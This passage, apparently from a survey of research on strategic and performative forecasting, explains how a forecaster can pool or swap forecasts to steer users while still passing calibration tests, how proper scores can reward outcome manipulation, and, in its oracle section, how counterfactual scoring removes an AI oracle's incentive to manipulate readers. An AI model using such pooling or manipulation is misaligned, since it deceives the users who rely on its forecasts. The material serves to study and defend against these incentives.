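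In one example, an event has a true probability of 20% on half the days and 80% on the other half. The user has four actions: two cautious ones, and two that have a high expected payoff only when one of the outcomes is likely. For the first half of the game, the forecaster announces "low" on the 20% days and "high" on the 80% days, and the user learns to trust her. She then swaps the labels. The event now happens on 80% of the "low" days, but the user's records still include the earlier "low" days, when it happened only 20% of the time. So after "low", the user shifts only as far as the cautious action suited to a probability between 25% and 50%. That action gives the forecaster her highest payoff.

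The forecaster's average payoff is 28/11, about 2.5, while calibrated forecasts could have earned her at most 2. The user averages 5, the same as from ignoring her and always taking one cautious action. With honest forecasts, the user would have averaged 6.4. The swap makes each label worthless over the whole game, so no fixed response to a label would have done better, and the user has no regret. A calibration test would have caught this forecaster, because the event happened 50% of the time under a label that stood for 20%.

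### What a small error buys

Any practical calibration test has to allow some error. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, work out how a forecaster would spend an error budget if users trust her as long as her ECE stays within it. For two actions, their solution is to keep pooling beyond the point at which the forecast is accurate. The heater firm would add more clear nights to its pile and go on saying 0.5:

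| ECE allowed | Nights with a forecast of 0.5 | Frequency of frost on those nights | Heater customer's loss per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50% | 3 |
| 0.05 | 70 | 43% | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 37.5% | 4 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 30% | 5 |

Perfect calibration at least guarantees that customers do no worse than they would with no forecast. That guarantee no longer holds at an ECE of 0.05, which many people would consider good. Each percentage point of error gives the firm two more nights in every hundred, and would give it five for a user with a threshold of 0.2.

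Feng and Tang find that when users have more options and the forecaster's payoff depends only on what she announces, her best forecasts are too high at the top of the range, too low at the bottom and accurate in the middle. They note that neural networks often show the same pattern and suggest that their result may explain it. The link is speculative because a network's training loss also depends on the outcome, and they acknowledge that their assumption may not fit such losses.

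A larger error budget can even help the user. Suppose a commentator's honest probabilities are 10% and 90%, equally often, and she earns 2 for announcing 5% or 95%, 1 for announcing 50%, and nothing for any other figure. If she has to be perfectly calibrated, she always announces 50%, and a user who predicts the outcome from her forecast is right half the time. With an error budget of 0.05, she announces 5% and 95%, and the user is right 90% of the time. Feng and Tang give another example of this effect.

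Some forecast errors change what users do without making them worse off. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, describe an event with a true probability of exactly 0.5 and users who switch from one action to another at that probability. If the forecast is 0.499, they all take the first action, and if it is 0.501, they all take the second. Both actions are equally good for each user at the true probability, but the forecaster may care a great deal about which one the whole population takes.

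*Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) replaces the fixed budget with a cost that grows with the error, and assumes that the customer knows the platform's motives. When the cost is low, the platform's forecasts are further from the truth and the customer responds to them less. When it is high, the platform can earn as much as it could by committing in advance to a policy of its choice. Guo and Shmaya conclude that the cost of miscalibration substitutes for the power to commit.

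The prosecutor might benefit from such a penalty. If he faces no penalty for what he says, he will say whatever leads to a conviction about every defendant, so the judge ignores him and convicts nobody. With a heavy penalty for miscalibration, she can believe his forecast of 0.5, and he gets 60 convictions. She is right about 70 defendants either way, so in this case only the prosecutor benefits from strict enforcement of calibration.

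### Testing the other standards on the pooled forecasts

The heater firm's forecasts of 0 and 0.5 are fully calibrated, so they are also decision calibrated for any number of actions and have zero U-calibration error and zero CDL. The customer correctly expects to lose 3 a night.

Tang and colleagues go further and turn decision calibration into a tool for persuasion. Their examples are a government agency whose forecasts of growing conditions influence which crops farmers plant, and an electricity company whose warnings encourage people to save power. Their algorithm searches a given class of predictors for the one that best serves the forecaster's aims while staying decision calibrated for a list of known users. It runs a game in which one player proposes predictors and an auditor puts more weight on the calibration conditions those predictors violate. With a single user, the forecaster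 does almost as well as if she and the user both knew the true distribution and she could commit to any policy based on the same predictors. The number of cases she needs grows only logarithmically with the number of predictors, but it also grows with 1/ε⁴ for a tolerance of ε.

Checking for omniprediction can reveal that the firm is withholding information only if the benchmark class contains a rule that uses some of that information and the loss class includes the loss function of a user whom the rule would help.

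Suppose the air is dry on 30 of the 100 nights, all of them among the 60 with a forecast of 0.5. Frost comes on 18 of the dry nights and 12 of the 70 damp ones. A customer who rents a heater only when the air is dry loses an average of 2.7 a night, compared with 3 when using the firm's forecasts, so the firm fails the test at any tolerance below 0.3. The gardener would lose 1.8 a night with that rule, compared with 1.2 when using the forecasts. If the loss class covered only gardeners like her, the firm would pass.

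It would also pass if the benchmark class contained no rule about humidity. Whoever sets the standard therefore has to base the benchmark class on the forecaster's information, which may be much more than users can see. If the prosecutor's knowledge comes from a file that nobody else has read, perhaps no rule based on public facts can expose him.

The result also depends on which nights are dry. If the 40 nights with a forecast of 0 were also dry, no rule based on humidity alone would serve the heater customer better than the forecasts. But among the nights with a forecast of 0.5, frost would still come on 60% of the dry ones and 40% of the damp ones, a difference that a multicalibration check would detect.

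Even when omniprediction rules out the firm's forecasts, it sets only a minimum standard. To meet that standard for the heater customer in the original example, the firm must bring the loss down to 2.7, which it can do by changing its forecast from 0.5 to 0 on six clear nights. It would then rent out heaters on 54 nights, 24 of them unnecessarily.

### Telling strategy from ignorance

Suppose another forecaster's instruments can rule out frost on 40 nights but give no information about the other 60. She too forecasts 0 on 40 nights and 0.5 on 60, and she is telling users all she knows. Her record is identical to the heater firm's, so no test that uses only forecasts and outcomes can distinguish them. The remedy is better instruments in her case and a forecaster with different incentives in the firm's.

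Even the base-rate forecaster is calibrated, so a good calibration record doesn't prove that a forecaster knows much, as Jain and Perchet emphasise. If the heater firm knew only the base rate, it would rent out no heaters to these customers. It gains from knowing the weather because it can then choose which nights to pool.

An auditor who can do more than read the record has several clues to look for:

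- **Forecasts that follow users' thresholds.** Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a judge who is left uncertain by the prosecutor's best policy is exactly indifferent between her two actions. If the heater firm cut its price to 4, its customers' threshold would fall to 0.4, and the firm would do best to say 0.4 on 75 nights. A change in the price of heaters doesn't affect an honest forecaster's instruments.
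- **Different answers from the same information.** The financial platform sometimes says 15% and sometimes 85% when its honest probability is 5%. An auditor who can rerun a model on identical inputs would notice, unless the model uses some irrelevant detail of the case in place of a coin flip.
- **Unused information.** The auditor can train a second model on the forecaster's inputs and see whether it can split the 0.5 pile into nights with more and less frost. Success shows that the forecasts leave something out, though the forecaster may simply have a worse model.

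None of these is conclusive alone. A forecaster may round to a few values to make her forecasts easier to read, and a popular threshold may happen to be a round number. Jain and Perchet leave open which statistical tests would make honesty the forecaster's best policy.

### Paying for sharpness

The pooled forecasts are less sharp than the honest ones (their variance is 0.06 instead of 0.21), so one remedy is to charge the forecaster for her Brier score. Suppose the heater firm makes a profit of 1 on each rental. Pooling gains it 30 rentals but adds 15 to its total squared error (60 nights at 0.25 each). A charge of more than 2 per unit of squared error therefore makes honest forecasts more profitable than pooled ones.

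For users with a threshold of t, the charge must be more than 1/t times the forecaster's profit, which is 5 times the profit at the gardener's threshold and 20 times at the nursery owner's. Whoever sets the charge must know roughly what the forecaster earns from users' actions, which forecasters have good reason to hide.

The calculation also assumes that the firm knows exactly when frost will come. Suppose instead that its honest probabilities were 0.49 on some nights and 0.51 on as many others. It could then forecast 0.5 on all of them, which would add only 0.0001 to each night's squared error and win an extra rental on half of them. Hardly any realistic charge would prevent this. The harm to customers is small, since one who rents at 0.49 pays 5 to avoid an expected loss of 4.9. A charge on squared error can therefore stop large distortions but leave small ones near users' thresholds.

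### Competing forecasters

Users could also consult several forecasters with different objectives. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who talks to several AI systems, none of whose objectives quite match hers. Each provider fixes its system's policy in advance, as a company does when it releases a model, and the user knows the policies before she decides which systems to consult and what to believe.

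The central assumption, *market alignment*, is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs, plus a constant, is within ε of the user's payoff for every action and outcome. For example, a doctor might consult models that drug companies sponsor. Each company's payoff rewards the choice of the best treatment, but also the choice of its own drug. Since each drug has a single maker, averaging over all the companies cancels these biases and leaves the doctor's own aim.

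Suppose also that a perfectly aligned provider could teach the user her best action. Then in every *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no provider could gain by changing only its own policy, the user does at most 2ε worse than she would with that aligned provider.

The courtroom example shows how the proof works. Suppose the prosecutor gets 1 for each correct verdict and 2 for each conviction, while the defence lawyer gets 1 for each correct verdict and 2 for each acquittal. Both know who is guilty. If the prosecutor were the judge's only adviser, he would still pool some innocent defendants with the guilty. If the defence lawyer were the only adviser, she would reveal nothing, because the judge acquits by default. But the average of their payoffs per case is always 1 plus the share of correct verdicts.

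Suppose the judge is right in 80% of cases, so that this average is 1.8. If either lawyer revealed everything, all verdicts would be correct and the average would be 2. At least one of them would therefore gain by revealing everything, so an 80% share can't be an equilibrium. The same argument rules out every share below 100%.

If the lawyers cared only about convictions and acquittals, no weighted average of their payoffs would depend on who is guilty. The smallest possible ε would then be 0.5 for a judge who gets 1 for a correct verdict, and the guarantee would be empty. The benefit of having several providers depends on whether their biases offset one another. Ten heater firms would be no better than one, because they all want customers to rent and could all pool the same nights.

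The theorem also assumes that the providers all have the same information, so it doesn't cover a firm that owns the only weather station. Collina and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Hossain and colleagues that working out the user's best response to several competing policies is computationally intractable in the worst case.

Two variants of the theorem relax its assumptions. In the first, a user who reports her beliefs honestly and responds smoothly needs to learn only roughly how good each action is. In the second, the user tries all the providers and then uses only the best one, and competition for her business gives a similar guarantee with no further assumption about how information is distributed. Both variants still require *market alignment*. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the model to markets with many users as well as many providers.

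To test whether market alignment is plausible, Collina and colleagues wrote a prompt representing a person's values, had a language model rephrase it 100 times, and collected judgements of 1,000 ethical scenarios under each version. The best weighted average of the rephrased prompts' judgements was much closer to the original prompt's judgements than those of any single rephrasing. They found the same with film ratings, and with survey answers from real people and existing language models.

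A weighted average chosen to fit the target can't do worse than the best single model, since it could put all the weight on that model, so only the size of the improvement is informative. The rephrased prompts are the most favourable case, because they are imperfect copies of the target and no shared incentive shaped their errors. The survey comparison is more relevant to real providers, but it concerns opinions. Commercial providers may share an interest in keeping users engaged, as the financial platform does, and averaging can't remove a bias they all have.

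## When the answer changes the outcome

The guarantees so far all assume that outcomes would have been the same whatever the forecaster said. This was true for the heater firm, which could change how many heaters people rented but not the weather. Forecasts about people often break this assumption. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default, charges a high interest rate, and so makes default more likely. The paper calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

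### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers use the figure when they decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces p, the probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5·(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

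An announcement is accurate if f(p) = p, which makes p a *fixed point* of f. This happens at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, where one of the brackets is zero.

| Announced probability | Resulting probability of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.147 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.054 |

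Suppose the newspaper covers many such banks. If it announces 0.1 for all of them, a tenth have runs. If it announces 0.9, nine tenths do. Both sets of forecasts are fully calibrated.

Suppose a small depositor loses 1 by withdrawing early and 5 if her money is still in the bank during a run. If the forecast probability of a run is 0.1, she leaves her money in and loses 0.5 on average. If it is 0.9, she withdraws and loses 1. In both cases her average loss is what she expected, and no other response to the forecast would have reduced it. She is still worse off with the 0.9 forecast, but regret doesn't measure that difference because it only compares her with people who responded differently to the same runs. The forecaster's choice between 0.1 and 0.9 determines how many banks fail, and calibration gives no reason to choose one over the other.

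Many companies regularly *retrain* a model on the data its last version produced. A newspaper that started at 0.5 would see runs at 47.6% of banks, announce 0.476 next, and drift down to 0.1, while one that started at 0.7 would drift up to 0.9. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it is already the best model for the data it produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. They prove that retraining leads to a single stable model if the loss is well behaved and outcomes respond weakly enough to the model. For one probability and squared error, this means that changing the forecast by 0.1 must change the true probability by less than 0.1. The example violates this condition near 0.6, where depositors react more strongly.

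### How a proper score can reward a false forecast

The last row of the table has the lowest Brier score. A forecaster who knows f and wants the best score will announce that a run is certain, and a run will then happen 95% of the time. The Brier score is proper, but that only guarantees that honest forecasting gives the best expected score when the forecast doesn't change the true probability. Here the forecaster can also improve the score by making the outcome easier to predict.

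Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this can happen with every strictly proper score, even when there is only one accurate forecast. If the function f is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never accurate, unless it is at an extreme such as 0 or 1. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) had already shown that proper scores can reward manipulation of yes/no events, and proposed a simple class of scores that removes this incentive in a model with audits.

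For a yes/no event and the Brier score, calculus gives the size of the error. Unless the best-scoring forecast is 0 or 1, it satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p)·(p − 0.5),

where f′(p) is the slope of f, or how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast. The forecaster exaggerates away from 0.5, and more so when she has more influence. An example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers filled in, is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2·(p − 0.5). The accurate forecast is 0.75. The best-scoring forecast is 0.83, which makes the true probability 0.77.

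If the slope is never more than L, the error is at most L/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar bound for any number of outcomes and any smooth enough proper score. They also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes, using the Brier score, and found an average Euclidean distance of 0.10 between the forecast and true probabilities. These were toy cases, so we can infer little from them about how much influence real forecasters have.

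For yes/no events, a different score can make the error as small as one likes, but its penalties for misreporting are then extremely uneven. With a slope of up to 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, one such score drops about 130,000 times as much for a small misreport near 2/3 as for the same misreport near 1/2. Any score with this property must provably be similarly uneven. With three outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

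A score that ensured accuracy would still affect which accurate forecast the newspaper chose. The proposed scores for yes/no events favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point, so whoever designs the score would need to know, for each question, whether the event is good or bad.

Oesterheld and colleagues prefer training that never rewards the forecaster for influencing the outcome. At each step, the method moves the forecast towards the current probability of the event, as if the forecast did not affect it. Under suitable conditions this leads to a fixed point, as retraining did for the bank. The training does not reward the forecaster for choosing one fixed point over another, but an unlucky starting point can still lead to a forecast of 0.9.

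### When no announcement comes true

Some forecasts prompt actions that make them wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a Covid wave is above 0.5. In this example, the wave comes if and only if there is no distancing, so no single forecast is accurate. A forecaster who retrains on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

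Sudden jumps like this are realistic. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff are much more likely to graduate than those just above it. They show that the forecaster can reach stable forecasts by learning from all past data. In the Covid example, she would announce the share of past periods with a wave. Whenever that share rose above 0.5, distancing would prevent the next wave and lower the share, so her forecasts would stay close to 0.5.

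More generally, Farina and Perdomo prove that any low-regret learning method produces a sequence of models whose random mixture is stable, however people respond. This means that no single model would have done noticeably better on the data that the mixture produced. Finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable, and in the Covid example there isn't one.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a similar result for calibration. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible. In 1954, Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that forecasts could influence outcomes and still be right on average, but gave no efficient way to find them. Perdomo's method finds randomised forecasts that pass a chosen list of calibration tests, with an error that shrinks like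 1/√n as the number of observations, n, grows.

The list can't include every test. In the Covid example, a wave follows every forecast just below 0.5 and no forecast just above it, so a hospital that prepares only when the forecast is above 0.5 is wrong every time. The umbrella user was also wrong every time, even though the forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated.

Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts can be the worst available. Suppose an event is certain after any forecast above 0.5, impossible after any forecast below 0.5, and has a 50% chance after a forecast of exactly 0.5. A forecaster who always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score of 0.25 is the worst that any forecast could get. A forecast of 0 or 1 would have scored a perfect 0.

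### Scoring answers that nobody reads

One response is to score the forecaster only when its answer can't affect the outcome. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*. In a small random share of cases, called *erasures*, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and gives the oracle a proper score. In all other cases, people read the answer only after the oracle has received a reward of zero and shut down. The oracle therefore does best by reporting what would happen if nobody read its answer, and it gains nothing by manipulating its readers.

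However, people usually read the answer, which predicts what would happen if they didn't. If the probability of a bank run is 0.3 without a forecast, the oracle's answer is 0.3, even if the probability falls to 0.25 once depositors read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read the forecast, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on read ones. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after people read a forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but the network was scored only on unread forecasts.

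Changing the outcome is an advantage when the forecast is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that predictions of future risks should ideally be self-defeating. A government wants to know how bad an epidemic would be without a warning so that it can prevent the epidemic. But a hospital that used the same forecast to set its budget would get the wrong figure, because the forecast leaves out the effect of the warning.

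The design also has practical costs:

- **Lost answers.** If one answer in a hundred goes unread, the oracle learns from only 100 of every 10,000 questions, and users lose one warning in a hundred. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model of the world that the oracle uses for planning.
- **Questions that need a reader.** The oracle can say whether a treatment will work only if someone tests the treatment even after an erasure.
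- **Second opinions.** If users respond to an erasure by asking another oracle, the first one will predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

Widespread use could worsen the second-opinion problem. Depositors who expect a figure every morning might panic when none appears, and the oracle would then correctly predict the panic.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of answers that are unlikely to be dangerous. This makes it harder for the oracle to manipulate people with a clever message, but a plain "yes" to "Will there be a run on this bank?" could still cause one.

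### A forecast for each action

The Covid forecaster can avoid her dilemma by forecasting that a wave will come without distancing and that none will come with it. Both forecasts are true whatever the government does. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if one knows only which factors influence which, an accurate forecast of this kind is guaranteed to exist if and only if the forecast can affect the outcome only through the stated action. A forecast of whether a bank run would follow each possible central bank decision wouldn't meet this condition, because depositors would also read it and could react to it.

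*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) extends omniprediction under a similar assumption, that the probability of an event depends only on the features of the case and the action taken. A predictor gives a probability for each action, and users choose the action with the lowest expected loss under those probabilities. The predictor is a *performative omnipredictor* if every user in a class does almost as well this way as with the best benchmark rule, when each rule is judged by the outcomes its own actions would produce.

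Suppose a city can send commuters one of two letters. Of those who live near a station, 70% drive to work after the first letter and 30% after the second. For everyone else, the figures are reversed. A toll-bridge operator wants people to drive, so it would send the first letter to those near a station and the second to the rest. The city wants the opposite and would swap the letters. A predictor that gives all four probabilities serves both. Kim and Perdomo prove that, for any class of bounded losses, a reasonably simple predictor can serve people who want accurate forecasts, people who want a particular outcome, and people who want its opposite, even if the true probabilities are too complicated to learn.

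Ordinary training can fail to give these users the predictions they need. If the city sends the letters at random, half of the commuters in each area drive, and so do half of those who receive each letter. A standard logistic regression with separate terms for location and letter will therefore predict 0.5 for everyone. Kim and Perdomo's algorithm compares predicted and actual outcomes under whole decision rules. Under the operator's rule, the predicted share of commuters who drive is 50%, but the actual share is 70%, so the algorithm corrects the predictor. The proof that this leads to omniprediction moves between real and simulated outcomes in the same three steps as before.

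A newspaper with three accurate forecasts had to choose an outcome for its readers, whereas a performative omnipredictor leaves that choice to the user. The original result covers yes/no outcomes and a finite list of actions. It doesn't cover settings where decisions change which cases arise, or where one person's action affects another's outcome, as withdrawals do in a bank run. The learning algorithm also needs data with randomly assigned actions.

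### Forecasts for actions that nobody takes

Without random assignment, a forecaster can lie about an action and make sure nobody finds out. Boeken and colleagues adapt a 2010 example from Othman and Sandholm that can be read as a choice between two treatments. Half of all patients recover with treatment A and a quarter with treatment B. The doctor picks the treatment with the higher forecast.

| Forecasts for A and B | Treatment chosen | Patients who recover | Expected Brier score |
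|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 (honest) | A | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | B | 25% | 0.19 |

The forecaster improves her score by lying about A, because recovery is easier to predict under B. Her record is perfectly calibrated, since a quarter of the patients who receive B do recover. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores can't in general prevent this kind of problem, even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action.

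One of several remedies they discuss is to pay the forecaster according to the user's own payoff, here the share of patients who recover, so that the forecaster's pay is halved if she steers the doctor to B. This rewards her for leading the doctor to the right treatment but not for forecasting accurately, since a forecast of 0.9 for A would lead to the same treatment. An added reward for accuracy corrects that, if it is too small to outweigh the difference between the treatments. But the payment depends on a particular user's aims. If the city's forecaster were paid according to the bridge operator's profits, she would have good reason to mislead the city.

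Another remedy is to subtract the part of the Brier score that comes from chance, which is 0.25 for treatment A and 0.19 for B. Both rows of the table then score zero, so the forecaster neither gains nor loses by lying about A. Boeken and colleagues also mention a 2025 proposal by Hudson in which several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game.

Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011 that the user take every action with some known probability and divide each score by the probability of the action taken. If doctors give the less promising treatment to 1% of patients, those patients' scores are multiplied by 100, so both forecasts matter equally on average. Lying about A now worsens the forecaster's expected score from 0.44 to 0.53. But some patients have to receive the treatment that looks worse, and the rare, heavily weighted scores make her results erratic unless the record is long. Some actions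 are also too harmful to try even once in a hundred cases; a central bank, for example, won't let a bank fail at random to test a forecast.

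## Tests with language models and the people who use them

Most of the results so far are theorems, and the main experiments on decision calibration used photographs. Language models are harder to test because they usually answer in text, without a list of probabilities. People also ask the models to recommend actions, and a recommendation can be bad even when the probability it is based on is good.

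### Long answers that support forecasts

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, by Band, Li, Ma and Hashimoto (2024), was an early attempt to connect text with forecasts. They call a model *linguistically calibrated* if readers of its answers can make calibrated forecasts on related questions. For example, a paragraph about a scientist might give a 30% chance that she studied in Prague. Readers later asked where she studied should be able to rely on 30% as the probability that it was Prague.

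"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in two stages. In the first, another language model merged several sampled paragraphs on the same topic, stating more confidence in claims that appeared more often, and Llama 2 learned to imitate the merged paragraphs. In the second, Llama 2 wrote a paragraph, a simulated reader used it to forecast the answer to a question, and a proper score of that forecast determined the reward. Because the answers were fixed facts, the model could not improve its score by changing the outcome, but it could learn to compensate for the simulated reader's habits, which real readers may not share.

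Simulated and human readers both made better-calibrated forecasts from these paragraphs than from paragraphs written by models fine-tuned for factual accuracy. Their forecasts were about equally accurate in both cases. The improvement in calibration carried over to scientific and biomedical questions. Later researchers have mostly checked the confidence of individual statements in long answers, and Tomov and colleagues note that few studies connect a language model's calibration with decisions.

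### What fine-tuning does to confidence

Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning, but it can leave the model far too confident. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compared it with supervised fine-tuning on three Qwen3 models. Supervised training used 500 questions with their correct answers. Reinforcement learning let the model reason first and rewarded it if its final answer was right. The paper measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its final answer, a single letter or word. The table shows results for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters. The training questions came from CommonsenseQA, so the OpenBookQA results show how well the findings carry over to other questions.

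| Training | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA ECE | OpenBookQA accuracy | OpenBookQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 0.168 | 91.6% | 0.072 |
| Supervised | 81.3% | 0.060 | 91.8% | 0.043 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.8% | 0.148 | 94.4% | 0.049 |
| Reinforcement learning with a correction | 82.4% | 0.106 | 95.6% | 0.018 |

Suppose a model is right 83.8% of the time and always reports a confidence near 1. A user who gains 1 from a right answer and loses 9 from a wrong one would accept every answer and lose 0.62 per question on average, whereas they would lose nothing by ignoring the model.

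To find the cause, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question from the models before fine-tuning. The models gave at least 94% of their final answers a probability above 0.99, so reinforcement learning had hardly any cautious answers to reward. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that led to a different answer, the model switched to that answer at least 92% of the time, again with a probability close to 1. The final probability therefore reflects which answer the reasoning supports, but not how likely the reasoning is to be right.

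Their correction makes the model spread its probability more evenly over the options after a wrong answer. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, it reduced ECE by up to 0.084. Supervised models were better calibrated, but they learned to answer without reasoning, so some of their advantage may come from that difference and not from the training method.

### Do models act on the confidence they state?

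*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models released in 2025 abstain more often when they are told that the penalty for a wrong answer is higher. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and set a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only if the model's confidence is above 0.99.

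The models' stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, which is what should happen if the forecast doesn't depend on the stakes. But their decisions hardly changed either, and they kept answering almost every question. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference.

The researchers then ignored the models' decisions and applied the right threshold to the stated confidence. The table shows average scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, for penalties of 10 or more. Each score is divided by 1 plus the penalty.

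| Model | Own decisions | Threshold applied afterwards | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 | 0.47 |

The threshold helped all ten models, but none reached 0, the score for never answering. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't act on it. But on these questions the stated confidence was also poor, and an asker who trusted it would have done better to ignore the model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Flash had an ECE of only 0.06. Its average score over all penalties was 0.366 with its own decisions and 0.386 with the threshold.

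### Separating bad forecasts from bad choices

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, split a model's regret into two parts. The *belief loss* is the regret of a user who best responds to the model's stated probability. The *optimization residual* is how much worse the model's own choice is than that best response, and it is negative when the model's choice is better. Only the belief loss matters to users who take the probability and make their own decisions.

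The researchers gave each model a table of past cases with up to five yes/no features, then asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case. Separately, they asked for a decision at each of nine thresholds. With at most one feature, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no consequential errors when they could reason first. With three features, switching off GPT-5.5's reasoning raised its regret from 0.005 to 0.029 of the largest possible loss, and 0.022 of that came from its choices. Even when the prompt supplied the probability, GPT-5.5 without reasoning picked the best action only 87% to 90% of the time.

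The belief losses are harder to interpret. Under the hidden rule that generated the data, the probability depended only on how many features were present, but the prompt didn't mention this. When the researchers instead defined the true probability as the frequency among past cases with exactly the same features, GPT-5.5's regret with reasoning and five features fell from 0.021 to about zero. The model had apparently based its estimates on these exact matches. With five features there are often only a few, so the estimates can be unreliable, but the prompt didn't rule out this method.

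Sun and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B in four ways. The table shows how regret changed on a hail-forecasting task, as a share of the largest possible loss. Negative numbers are improvements.

| What the training rewarded | Belief loss | Total regret, forecast and choice in separate conversations | Total regret, choice made after the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate forecasts | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
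| Good decisions | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Each, in separate examples | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| Accurate forecasts, then choices that follow from them | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.122 |

Training on decisions produced the best recommendations for a user who states the costs and wants only an action. But it barely improved the probabilities, so it did little for users who decide for themselves. Training on forecasts improved the probabilities much more than the recommendations, and the model used its better forecasts well only when they were already in the conversation. Rewarding each skill separately gave large improvements in all three columns. The researchers could make these comparisons because they simulated the weather and so knew its true probabilities, which are not known for real weather.

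### When the stakes change the forecast

Telling a language model the stakes before asking for a probability may change the probability it gives. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) found this in six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. The researchers turned 200 cases from 20 public datasets into short descriptions and asked each model for a probability. In a new conversation, they added the costs of both kinds of error and asked for a probability and an action.

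In one case, a college must decide whether to offer support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile when the probability of dropping out is above about 0.09. With direct prompts, adding costs like these changed the models' probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 on average, after allowing for random variation between answers. Between a quarter and a half of the models' decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply.

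This differs from the steady confidence that Wang and colleagues observed. Their models were mostly larger and reported confidence in their own answers rather than the probability of an outside event. Testers should therefore check whether the stakes influence either kind of probability.

Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned the models to repeat their original probability and choose the best response to it. This reduced the average shift to between 0.02 and 0.12 when the models answered directly. Models that learned to write out the calculation made the fewest decision errors. When the costs were described in familiar ways, three of the six had error rates below 2%. They did worse when the costs were described in a new way, such as a bet instead of an insurance payment. The training target was the model's own probability, so a model could pass these tests while being consistently wrong about who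 drops out.

The researchers also replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence. Without fine-tuning, directly prompted models correctly identified whether a cost was missing, and which one, in 11% to 43% of cases. After fine-tuning, five of the six models did so at least 93% of the time. For those five, combining this check with a separate model for complete problems gave the right result in 88% to 99% of cases.

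### Decision calibration on language models

To avoid calibrating every possible wording of an answer, Tomov and colleagues ask a model the same question 20 times and sort the replies into the outcomes that matter for the task, such as ratings from 0 to 5. The share of replies in each group is the forecast. They then correct the forecasts using examples with known answers and output the answer with the lowest expected loss.

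On a task of rating how similar two sentences are, Dirichlet calibration reduced the average error of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters from 1.18 points to 0.67. But on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, three of the four models tested scored best after calibration by never answering. They avoided a negative score but were no more useful than a forecaster who always predicts the base rate.

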